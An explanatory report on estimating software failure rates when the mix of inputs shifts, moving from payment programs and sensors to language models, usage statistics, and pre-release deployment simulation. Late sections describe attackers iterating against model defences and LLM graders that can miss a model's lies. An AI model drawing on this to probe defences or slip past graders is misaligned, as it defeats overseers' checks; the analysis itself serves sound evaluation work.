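| Timing and load | Arrival times, demands waiting, processor and disk use | A slow simulator (below) |
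| Stored state | Time since restart, contents of buffers | Ladkin's temperature sensor |
| Surrounding equipment | Hardware, other programs, radio signals | The GPS jammer |
| Users | Who they are, and what they count as a failure | Epic's sepsis alert |

Littlewood and Strigini's example for timing is a program that picks one of the messages waiting for it. If testers run it with a simulator that is slower than the real plant, messages arrive further apart and there is usually only one to pick. In the plant, several may be waiting at once. The logs from testing and from the plant could contain the same messages in the same proportions, even though the program rarely had to choose between messages during testing.

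### Frequency tables

The simplest check is to sort the demands in both logs into classes and compare the counts. Suppose the supplier of the payment program wants to use the town shop's record for a second shop, and has 1,000 payments from each shop.

| Demand class | First shop | Second shop | Expected in each if the profiles are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 890 | 880 | 885 |
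| Refund | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Foreign-currency payment | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The standard chi-squared test squares each difference between an observed and an expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here the total is 3.4. If the two shops had the same profile, the total would exceed 6.0 about one time in 20, so by the usual convention the difference isn't significant. But if foreign payments really are 2% of the second shop's business, its pfd is 0.0011, nearly twice the first shop's 0.0006.

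With very long logs, the test has the opposite fault of detecting differences too small to matter. If refunds made up 9.8% of a million logged payments at one shop and 10% of a million at the other, the total would be about 22, which is highly significant, but the pfd would differ by less than 1%.

An assessor needs to know how large the difference could be, rather than whether there is one. If 20 of 1,000 payments are foreign, the 95% upper limit on the foreign share is about 2.9%. With that share and the first shop's ten failure-free foreign payments, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0087 on the second shop's pfd, compared with 0.003 for the first shop. Either limit could be wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

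When the log is short, the estimate of a class's share depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) avoids choosing a single prior by using the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes only the prior's weight, s, measured in demands. If m of the M demands in the log belong to a class, its estimated share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With s = 2, a class that never appeared in 50 demands has an estimated share between 0 and 3.8%.

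Past and future use can match on each variable separately and still differ in how the variables combine. Littlewood and Strigini describe a test generator for hospital software that is given the percentages of patients who are male (45%) and pregnant (10%). If it assigns sex and pregnancy independently, 4.5% of its patients will be pregnant men. Similarly, two plants may each have high temperature 10% of the time and high vibration 10% of the time. If the two conditions are unrelated in the first plant and always coincide in the second, they occur together 1% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. Software that fails only when both are high would fail ten times as often in the second plant.

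A table of every combination soon becomes too big to fill. The 36 on/off inputs of Bishop's controller have about 69 billion combinations, so a million demands would leave more than 99.99% of the cells empty. Haensel and colleagues use far coarser classes but still pool counts from a whole fleet, because one vehicle would fill the table too slowly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes most dependencies between conditions with a few parameters, which engineers can check against data with correlation tests. This needs far less data than a full table but misses any dependency the engineers left out.

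### Counting which code runs

Bishop's counts of how often each segment of code runs could reveal a condition that nobody had listed. If a program has code for a lost GPS signal, a jammer will make that code run, even if the assessors have never thought about GPS.

The counts don't include the values that the code handles. The conversion that failed on Ariane 5 was part of software that also ran during Ariane 4 flights, so the counts would probably have been the same for both rockets until the computer shut down. The counts also omit the order in which segments run. Getting them requires running the software on inputs from the new setting, whereas a table of demand classes can come from the log of the system already in use there.

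### Comparing samples without classes

Some two-sample tests also work without classes. One widely used kind starts with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two demands are, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. The analyst averages the scores for pairs within the past sample, for pairs within the future sample, and for pairs with one demand from each. If the two samples come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal. To judge whether a gap between them could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly pools the two samples, splits the pool at random and recalculates the averages.

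These tests lose power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, as the number of variables grows. Suppose the variables are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two demands from the same source then averages 2 per variable. If the mean of one variable shifts by 1 in the future sample, the average squared distance between a past and a future demand is larger by 1. It rises from 2 to 3 with a single variable, but only from 200 to 201 with 100 variables, where squared distances vary by about 28 from pair to pair.

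*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) found that all the kernel and distance tests it studied became less able to detect a difference as variables were added, even when the true difference between the distributions stayed constant. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) slowed this loss by combining several kernels, but every test it compared still became weaker. So a test on hundreds of variables that finds no difference is poor evidence that two streams of demands are alike.

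Littlewood and Strigini also point out that checking whether test cases follow the intended distribution can't show that the software will meet that distribution in use. At Sizewell B, such a check could have confirmed that the simulated pipe breaks had the sizes the engineers specified, but not that real pipe breaks would have those sizes.

### Weighting by the frequency ratio

An assessor who accepts that the two profiles differ can weight each past demand by its future frequency divided by its past frequency. The weighted share of failures then estimates the future pfd. Correcting a record by class uses the same calculation, which in principle works for any variables, including continuous ones. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states the main condition, that past use must cover every input that can occur in future. *Probabilistic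 Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sets the same condition for reusing existing test results, which must include every class.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. As *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains, an average in which a few observations have very large weights behaves as if it came from a much smaller sample. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

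(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the town shop's 1,000 payments and the airport's profile, the weights are 0.67 for an ordinary payment, 1 for a refund and 30 for a foreign payment, which give an effective sample size of about 105. An assessor shouldn't put this figure into the formula for a clean record. The result would be a bound of 0.03 instead of the worst-case 0.09, because effective sample size describes how much an average typically varies, not the worst case.

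Small differences in many variables can together have the same effect as a large difference in one. Suppose a program's behaviour depends on d independent on/off conditions, each on half the time in the past and 60% of the time in future. Reweighting past demands to match future use multiplies a demand's weight by 1.2 for each condition that was on and by 0.8 for each that was off. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one condition and 1.04^d for d of them, and the effective sample size is roughly the real sample size divided by that number.

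| Conditions included | Effective sample size of 10,000 past demands |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6,760 |
| 50 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 4 |

*Stratified Learning* (2021) similarly warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as variables are added. One remedy is to cap the largest weights, but these apply to the demands that will become much more common. If the assessor capped the town shop's weights at 10, foreign payments would count as 10% of the airport's use instead of 30%, and the estimated pfd would fall from 0.0151 to 0.0051.

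*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* recommends choosing a subset of the variables before weighting. If only ten of the 200 conditions affect whether the program fails, and the assessor knows which ten, dropping the other 190 raises the effective sample size from 4 to 6,760.

### Inputs that nobody has seen

None of these methods gives a useful result for a class of demand that is missing from the log, but its absence limits how common it is likely to be. If a class makes up a share p of use, the chance that N independent demands include none of it is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, as in the confidence bound for a clean record. A class that never occurred in 3,000 demands may still account for one demand in 1,000.

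An assessor who wants to show that fewer than one demand in 1,000 at the new site is unlike anything in the old record needs a log of about 3,000 demands from the new site, all of familiar kinds. Testing the software directly at the new site would take the same number of demands to support a pfd of one in 1,000. Logging is still easier, because the old equipment can keep running in the meantime and nobody has to decide whether each output was correct.

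The 3/N rule fails if the demands aren't independent. The leap-year program's record included no 29 February, so by the rule that date should account for at most one hour in 11,700. Its true share is one in 1,461, eight times as high. The recorded hours were consecutive and ended just before that date, so they weren't a random sample of the calendar.

The assessor also has to name the missing class of demand before looking at the log. In a log of 1,000 lottery tickets with numbers drawn from a million, each missing number has a share well under 0.3%, but together the missing numbers account for at least 99.9% of future tickets. Unless someone can list the unfamiliar kinds of demand in advance, the assessor needs an estimate of their total share of future use.

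Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. The chance that the next demand belongs to a class that hasn't occurred before is approximately

(number of classes seen exactly once) / N

The expected number of classes seen exactly once in N demands is about N times the chance that the next demand belongs to a class not yet seen. A class with share p has a chance p(1 − p)^N of being absent from N demands and then turning up on the next. Its chance of occurring exactly once in N demands is N · p(1 − p)^(N−1), which for a rare class is almost exactly N times as large. Summing both chances over all classes gives the result. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) gives the general formula for classes seen any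 number of times, and notes that it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

A car-park barrier might log 10,000 demands of 30 kinds, with only one kind occurring exactly once, so the estimated chance that its next demand is of a new kind is one in 10,000. A help desk might also log 10,000 requests, half of them of 20 common kinds and half spread evenly over 10,000 rare kinds. About 3,030 of the rare kinds will have occurred exactly once, so the next request has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind. After 40,000 requests, the chance is still about 7%. Requests to a language model have a much longer tail of rare kinds, and Zhao warns that records of them may include few examples of some important tasks.

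*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) reports that the estimator does nearly as well as one given the true probabilities in advance, and that its advantage is greatest for rare items. Practitioners use the plain observed frequency for common items, so they have to choose a cut-off between the two methods.

The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor divides the demands. The town shop's log has three classes, all seen at least ten times, so the estimated chance of a new kind of payment is zero. If the assessor divided foreign payments by currency, and three currencies had occurred once each, the estimate would be 0.3%. The log of Ladkin and Littlewood's operating system never repeats a sequence, so every entry is a class seen once and the estimate is 100%.

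*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find security flaws. It treats the program's different behaviours as species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. If every flaw would count as a new species, the chance that the next input will expose a new flaw is at most this estimate, and it may be lower because new behaviour isn't always a failure. The estimate applies only to inputs from the fuzzer, and an attacker or an ordinary user will send different ones.

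### Why a comparison needs a hypothesis

Two streams of demands can pass every check and still differ on the few inputs that cause failure. Littlewood and Strigini imagine control software that behaves very differently when a temperature is within a narrow critical range, which happens 1% of the time. If it happens 3% of the time in a new plant, and all the failures are in this range, the software will fail three times as often there. The Kolmogorov test, a standard way to compare a sample with an expected distribution, measures the largest gap between their cumulative percentages. With 1,000 readings, a gap must be about 4.3 percentage points to be significant. The gap here is at most two points, so the new plant would usually pass.

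An engineer who suspected that the critical range mattered would count those readings separately. If the old plant's profile predicted ten and the engineer counted thirty, the difference would be clear. The data are the same in both cases, and the engineer finds the difference by knowing the program.

Assessors also rely on hypotheses when they decide which differences to ignore. Telephone switches in different places handle different area codes, and testers usually assume that this doesn't affect failures. Littlewood and Strigini think the assumption is reasonable but note that a switch may treat two-digit and three-digit codes differently. Testers could check this by inspecting the design, whereas comparing the mix of calls at two sites would show only that the codes differ.

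Even perfect knowledge of the new inputs may not be enough. Suppose 10% of one hospital's patients develop sepsis, and an alert goes off for 80% of them and for 10% of the others, or 17% of all patients. At a second hospital it goes off for 31%. Two explanations fit these figures equally well:

| | First hospital | Second hospital, if sepsis is more common but looks the same | Second hospital, if an alert means the same but more patients trigger one |
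|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all patients | 2% | 6% | 1.7% |
| False alarms, as a share of all patients | 9% | 7% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 11% | 13% | 18% |

In the first explanation, the alert still goes off for the same share of patients with sepsis and the same share of patients without it. In the second, the chance that a patient has sepsis, given an alert or no alert, stays the same. A log of alerts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that no method can estimate accuracy on new data without assuming something about the kind of shift. Some methods seem to need no such assumption because they have worked in many experiments. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023)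 argues that anyone who uses them is assuming that whatever made them work before will also hold for the next shift.

Doctors at the second hospital could settle the question by checking a sample of patients for sepsis. They would learn more from a few hundred correct diagnoses than from any number of further alerts without diagnoses.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

An assessor who has data on outcomes as well as inputs may still lack detail about the outcomes. For example, a log may record that an automated vehicle's monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much this missing detail matters for their monitor.

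In their example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a limit no stricter than that. The assessor also judges that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10^15. These figures are illustrative, and no real monitor has such a record. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, the missing detail makes no difference, because there are no failures to classify.

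Suppose the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. To restore 95% confidence, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 10^10 more decisions without failure if the log does not give the type, and about 10^13 if it does.

The assessor with less information therefore reaches the less cautious conclusion. Suppose the failure was a missed hazard, and the assessor considers it possible that a good monitor almost never misses a hazard and that nearly all its failures are false alarms. A missed hazard would then be about 100,000 times as likely from an unacceptable monitor as from a good one, so it is very strong evidence against this one. If the log records only "failure", that evidence is lost, because a good monitor near the acceptable limit fails almost as often as one just beyond it.

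The result is worse if the assessor can't put any lower limit on each type separately. A good monitor might then never miss a hazard, so a single missed hazard reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further operation can't restore it.

When the log is incomplete, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between false alarms and missed hazards, then using the lowest result to be cautious. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed hazards or one of each.

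Peter Popov compared two Bayesian assessments of automated vehicles. One modelled the vehicles' operating modes, while the other ignored them and used conservative inference. The second wasn't always the more cautious, so an assessor who applies a conservative method to a single total of trips and failures may still claim too much, even if the operational profile hasn't changed.

Logging the outcome can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened otherwise, and their answer depends on a model of how other road users behave. The raw data are therefore worth keeping. In a large US trial of connected vehicles, the equipment recorded video and took sensor readings ten times a second, and analysts later went back through the records to add the road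 layout, the lighting and the weather.

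## What counts as typical use of a general-purpose language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts whatever text people type, and often images and files. Engineers at Sizewell B could describe the accidents their software had to recognise, and an automated vehicle has a stated operational design domain. The supplier of a general-purpose language model has no such description to start from, and many customers use the model in ways the supplier never planned.

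### Why the demands are hard to list

Anyone who studies how people use these models has to decide how finely to sort their requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses 53 categories, while Anthropic's January 2026 usage report counts over 3,000 distinct work tasks. Both lists leave out features that can affect the model's answer. Zhao would also distinguish requests by the user's language and expertise, the conversation so far, and the documents the model has to read.

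Even a coarse profile soon becomes unmanageable. With 53 kinds of task, ten languages, three levels of expertise and five kinds of attached document, there are 7,950 demand classes. An assessor who knew nothing about the future mix would need 3,000 failure-free tests in each class, or nearly 24 million tests, for a 95% bound of one failure in 1,000. A log of past requests would still miss some kinds of request, because many kinds are rare, as at the help desk in the Good-Turing example.

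Many tasks also run over several turns. A user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a new version of the model changes the inputs as well as the failures. The payment program did not affect what its customers bought. Replaying old conversations to a new model is also a problem, because the recorded user messages were replies to the old model's answers.

The number of turns per task varies between products. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 prompts. The median session for the same task in Claude Code, a tool that can work for a long time on a single instruction, takes one. If one post in 100 were unusable in both products, an assessor who counted prompts would find one failure in 1,300 for chat and one in 100 for Claude Code. Zhao therefore treats a whole task as the demand.

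If the model searches the web or a company's files before it answers, what it finds is part of the input, so the same question about refunds becomes a different demand when someone edits the policy page. Models that use tools to act for the user, usually called agents, also change the conditions for their own later steps. Zhao leaves agents out of his proposals. He says a demand on an agent may be a complete mission, and an assessor would also have to check the agent's intermediate actions, since it can do damage on the way to the right answer.

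People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who sorted the answers of three families of language models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. The second model has fewer failures if declining counts as one (30 against 40), but the first has fewer if only wrong answers count (10 against 25). A student might accept counting a declined question as a failure, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

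Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues overlooked some wrong answers, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model works. Where people disagree about the right answer, even the best possible program has an error rate above zero, as Zhao and colleagues point out for image classifiers.

### Reliability for a stated group of users

Zhao responds to these difficulties by treating reliability as a property of a model and a population of users together. A reliability claim has to name the users, the service they need, what counts as a failure, and the model version. On this view, a model has no general reliability, only a rate at which particular users will see a particular kind of failure.

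Reliability in typical use differs from a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions because these expose weaknesses, so the questions may not represent ordinary use. Zhao accepts that benchmark results can support a reliability claim, but only if someone shows how the questions relate to what users will ask.

His example is a customer-support service that answers billing questions. The model reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies. It can recommend that staff take over, but it can't change an account. The company will accept a version only if the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures might include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is over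 when it isn't. The company also has to decide how to count conversations customers abandon, and which changes to the service or its users require a new assessment.

Suppose the company estimates the failure probability at 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit, but the company should not accept the service because the upper bound is too high. Zhao's figures are hypothetical and correspond to 12 failures in about 670 conversations. If failures continued at the same rate, the company would need about 1,450 conversations in total to bring the bound below 2.5%.

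That number is correct only if the conversations are independent. If they instead come in groups of ten, with each group about a single billing error, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The 1,450 conversations then give only as much information as about 760 independent ones.

The calculation also depends on marking every conversation correctly. Companies often use another language model as the judge because it is cheap, and Zhao notes that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations and misses 20% of bad ones. A true failure rate of 1.8% would then appear as 2.4%, and about 40% of flagged conversations would be false alarms. Staff could estimate these error rates by checking a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

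Keeping the version fixed is also difficult because, besides the model, the service includes standing instructions, a search system, filters, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. Zhao cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

Defining the users more narrowly makes the record more relevant but smaller. If 1% of the company's customers write in Welsh, 1,450 conversations include about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 went well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for Welsh speakers would be 18%. Zhao suggests combining evidence across groups where that is justifiable, and otherwise admitting that the evidence doesn't support the claim. He presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested all of it against what users later experienced.

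### How often a task occurs and how people word it

Two people can word the same request differently. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same result for "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model may answer one wording of a request correctly and fail on another that means the same thing.

Zhao therefore describes use in two layers. The operational profile gives the probability P(d) of each task d. A second distribution, K(x|d), gives the probability that these users will express task d as the particular input x, including its wording, layout and spelling. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

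pfd = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x|d) · f(x)

with the first sum over tasks and the second over the ways of expressing each one. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, f(x) is now a probability instead of 0 or 1.

Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, gave LLaMA-2-13B the same tasks in prompt formats that differed but kept the same meaning. Each prompt included a few worked examples. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, and the choice of format could change which of two models scored higher.

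Sclar and colleagues found that a model's accuracy could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between prompt formats. That largest gap was in a 2023 model, so the figure can't be applied to current ones. How much such a gap matters depends on how often people use each format, and Sclar and colleagues didn't measure that. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with one format and 14% of the time with another. If one user in 100 writes in the worse format, the model is right 89% of the time overall, and if half of them do, it is right 52% of the time.

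A sample of real messages from a log already includes the different ways users word their requests, and Zhao warns against counting that variation again as a separate risk. Testers who write one tidy question for each task miss the variation. They could use a program to generate paraphrases, but they would still have to check that each one keeps the original meaning and find out how often users write that way.

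### A calculation for a stated mix of tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that calculates a reliability figure from a profile and a set of test results. The paper defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure when the tasks come from a stated operational profile.

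The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and divides each domain into subdomains. If W_i is domain i's share of use, Ω_ij is the share of subdomain j within that domain, and θ_ij is the chance of success on a task in that subdomain, then the chance of success on the next task is

p = Σ W_i · Σ Ω_ij · θ_ij

This is the formula for demand classes, with success in place of failure and one more level. HIP-LLM's main addition is to treat subdomains of the same domain as related when estimating θ, so good results in Python raise the estimate for C++, but good results in law do not.

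A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the assessor believes that the chance of success in a typical subdomain is μ, and gives that belief the weight of ν tests. After C successes in N tests, the estimate is

(C + μ · ν) / (N + ν)

Few assessors could defend an exact μ or ν, so HIP-LLM accepts a range for each and produces a range of estimates. If μ is between 80% and 90% and ν is between 30 and 100, six successes in ten tests give an estimate between 75% and 87%. After 600 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is between 61% and 63%. The full method also revises μ and ν as results arrive from the whole domain.

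Sharing evidence in this way helps where tests are scarce, but it can overestimate the model's reliability in an unusual subdomain. In this example, the model succeeds about 60% of the time in one such subdomain, and ten tests gave the same figure, but the lowest estimate was 75% because the assessor expected the subdomain to resemble its neighbours. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound, by contrast, uses the worst case for any class with few tests.

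Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models with four sets of test questions. Two of the sets test reading. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H contains high-school-level multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The table shows what different mixes of the two question types would mean for users, assuming these scores are exact and tasks are independent.

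| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o: next answer correct | GPT-4o: next ten all correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: next answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% |
| 20% | 84% | 17% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 4% | 87% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% |

GPT-4o's success rate is 84% if four in five questions are of the easier kind and 62% if four in five are of the harder kind. Someone who needs ten correct answers in a row is about 19 times as likely to get them with the first mix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores almost the same on both tests, so its users would hardly notice a change in the mix.

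All these mixes are illustrative. The paper tries 10%, 52% and 90%, and 52% is RACE-H's share of the questions in the two sets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also weight the domains by their share of the questions, which makes coding 15% of use and reading 85%, and they say that such weights are unsuitable for real deployments.

The 55.2% is also doubtful. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, scored 82% on the same questions, yet the paper's discussion of the results ranks GPT-4o above the smaller model on RACE-H. The score and the ranking can't both be right. If GPT-4o had also scored 82%, the 80/20 and 20/80 mixes would give 89% and 84%. The example shows how the method responds to uneven scores, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o's scores are that uneven.

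How testers scored success made less difference in one trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks with one attempt at each, and 49.4% when it had three attempts at each and needed only one to work.

HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new session, with no context from earlier ones. To see how much this matters, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked 300 BoolQ questions in one unbroken conversation, which grew to about 200 kilobytes of text. They then recalculated reliability with BoolQ success rates of 94% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and the results changed smoothly. But they only tried cases in which the earlier conversation helped, not one in which an early mistake caused more mistakes later.

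### What people ask for

The companies that run these models publish the largest measurements of use, which could supply HIP-LLM's weights. In 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. According to a summary from the United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up 29% of messages by June 2025, while writing and seeking information made up 24% each. Programming made up 4.2%, compared with 15% for coding in HIP-LLM's test sets.

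Figures like these depend on which messages the analysts count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and Codex, its coding product. OpenAI says the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was moving from its chat product to automated programs that call the model directly. A log of chats alone would show a decline in coding, even if people were using the model for coding as much as before.

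Use also differs by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian sample, compared with 27% worldwide in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, partly because the Indian users were younger and more of them were students.

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use public collections of conversations, which can give a very different profile of use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares the Australian part of one collection, WildChat, with OpenAI's worldwide data. It finds that writing has nearly the same share of work conversations in both, 38% and 40%, but that self-expression makes up 41% of conversations outside work in the Australian sample and 11% in OpenAI's data. The comparison can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the collection, but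 an assessor who used the Australian sample to test a model on conversations outside work would give self-expression nearly four times the weight it has in OpenAI's data.

The mix also changes over time. Until this year Anthropic based each report on a seven-day sample. The March report used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Anthropic now samples continuously, so it can compare hours and days in its June report. The table gives some of the changes that the two companies have measured, and its last column shows how many times larger each share became.

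| Kind of use | Comparison | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information, ChatGPT | mid-2024 to mid-2025 (14% to 24%) | 1.7 |
| Personal conversations, Claude | weekday to weekend (35% to just under 50%) | 1.4 |
| Recipes, Claude | daily average to 6 p.m. | 2.3 |
| Translation and language learning, Claude | world to Brazil | about 6 |
| Tax, Claude | average day in May to 14 April | 8 |

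The figure for Brazil comes from Anthropic's third usage report. The April peak in tax requests came just before the American filing deadline, and a sample from one week in February would have missed it.

Bishop and Povyakalo's method multiplies the upper bound by the largest of these ratios. A year of change in the main ChatGPT topics would less than double the bound, and an assessor could make up for that with twice as many tests. But if the tests followed Claude's use on an average day in May, the bound for 14 April would be at least eight times as high. The narrow categories vary much more than the broad ones, including within a single day and between two countries.

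The method assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same, so the small change in the broad topics is less reassuring than it looks. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which alone is about 10% of all messages, and many other kinds of advice. The share of practical guidance could stay at 29% while the questions within it changed completely.

New features can bring kinds of requests that are rare in older records. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A record from before the release might include few such requests, and none that used the new generator.

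The users are changing too. By June 2026, over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, also reports that the ten most common tasks on Anthropic's chat product fell from 24% of use in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. When use is spread over more tasks, the same number of tests leaves fewer for each task.

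### Users who learn what works

Some of the change comes from users gaining experience with the model. OpenAI followed a sample of accounts created from October 2025 onwards. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many of the 53 categories. The number of categories could not fall, because it counts every category a person has ever used.

Anthropic found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful answer. NeuronFeed reports that people who have used Claude for at least six months have a 10% higher success rate than newer users. PPC Land says that the gap remains after Anthropic accounts for the type of task, the model and the country. This could mean that people learn to write better requests. But people whose requests keep failing may also give up within six months, which would leave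 a more successful group even if nobody learned anything.

A record from experienced users is a poor guide to how often a model will fail for new ones. Suppose a model fails on 5% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. New users can't tell which are which and send equal numbers of each, so the model fails 27.5% of the time. Experienced users have learned to send only one hard request in every ten, so they see failures 9.5% of the time. If a company measured reliability with experienced users and then gave the model to new ones, the failure rate would nearly triple.

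Improving the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a new version fails on only 40% of hard requests, and experienced users hear that it is better and go back to sending equal numbers of easy and hard requests. Their failure rate rises from 9.5% to 22.5%, although the new version is at least as good on every kind of request. Someone using the old logs would not have predicted this, because users had stopped sending the requests that the old version couldn't handle.

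A company can reduce the problem by recording how long each person has used the model and reporting failure rates separately for new and experienced users. It can also ask users what they have stopped trying, since the log won't contain those requests.

### Users who search for failures

Other users want the model to fail. They may be trying to get instructions the supplier wants withheld, or to extract another customer's data. Zhao excludes these users from the sampling model because they choose their inputs in response to the system's defences. He would support a security claim separately from the reliability claim, using deliberate attacks and worst-case reasoning.

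If one input in 1,000 of a certain kind gets past the defences, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. An assessor can therefore take 3,000 demands without a failure as good evidence that failures are rare, but an attacker can make that many attempts to find one. Real attackers would probably need fewer, since they learn from unsuccessful attempts. They can then reuse the successful input and give it to other people, so a failure that made up a tiny share of past use can become common within a day.

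A widely used model is likely to have some users who look for weaknesses. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. If one in a million of them looks for weaknesses, that is more than 1,000 people, but their messages would be very rare in a random sample of the log. If the sample included a few of their failed attempts, an assessor might count these as evidence that the defences work, even though the attackers would be looking for an input that isn't in the sample yet.

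Corrections don't make attackers' inputs more predictable. When the supplier blocks one method, attackers look for another, so the attacks in last month's log are the ones least likely to succeed next month. An assessor can hope that a large, recent sample of ordinary requests resembles the next few weeks of use, but a recent sample of attacks contains mainly methods the supplier has already had a chance to block.

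## Whether recorded conversations predict a new model's failures

When the payment program moved from the town shop to the airport, the software stayed the same but its use changed. Suppliers of language models often have the opposite problem. Much the same people use a new version and ask it for much the same things, but it is a different program, so the old version's failure rate may be a poor guide to the new one's. In the sum Σ p(x) · f(x), suppliers can still estimate p from the old record, but someone has to measure f again.

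One way to predict a new model's failures is to give it old requests before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this method, which they call deployment simulation, on models that their employer, OpenAI, had released.

### How the replay works

1. Analysts draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
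2. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
5. For each kind, old or new, the analysts fix a set of grading instructions, and another language model uses them to label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
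6. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real replies and compare the rates.

Replacing only one reply in a recorded conversation avoids replaying messages that users wrote in response to the old model. But the forecast then leaves out what users would do next in response to the new model. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't improve the estimates much.

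The forecast is a failure rate per reply, whereas Zhao would count a whole task as one demand. The forecast can therefore be well below the share of conversations that contain a failure.

The check after release tests whether the analysts predicted what the grader would flag, not whether the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half of a model's lies in both replays and real conversations, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

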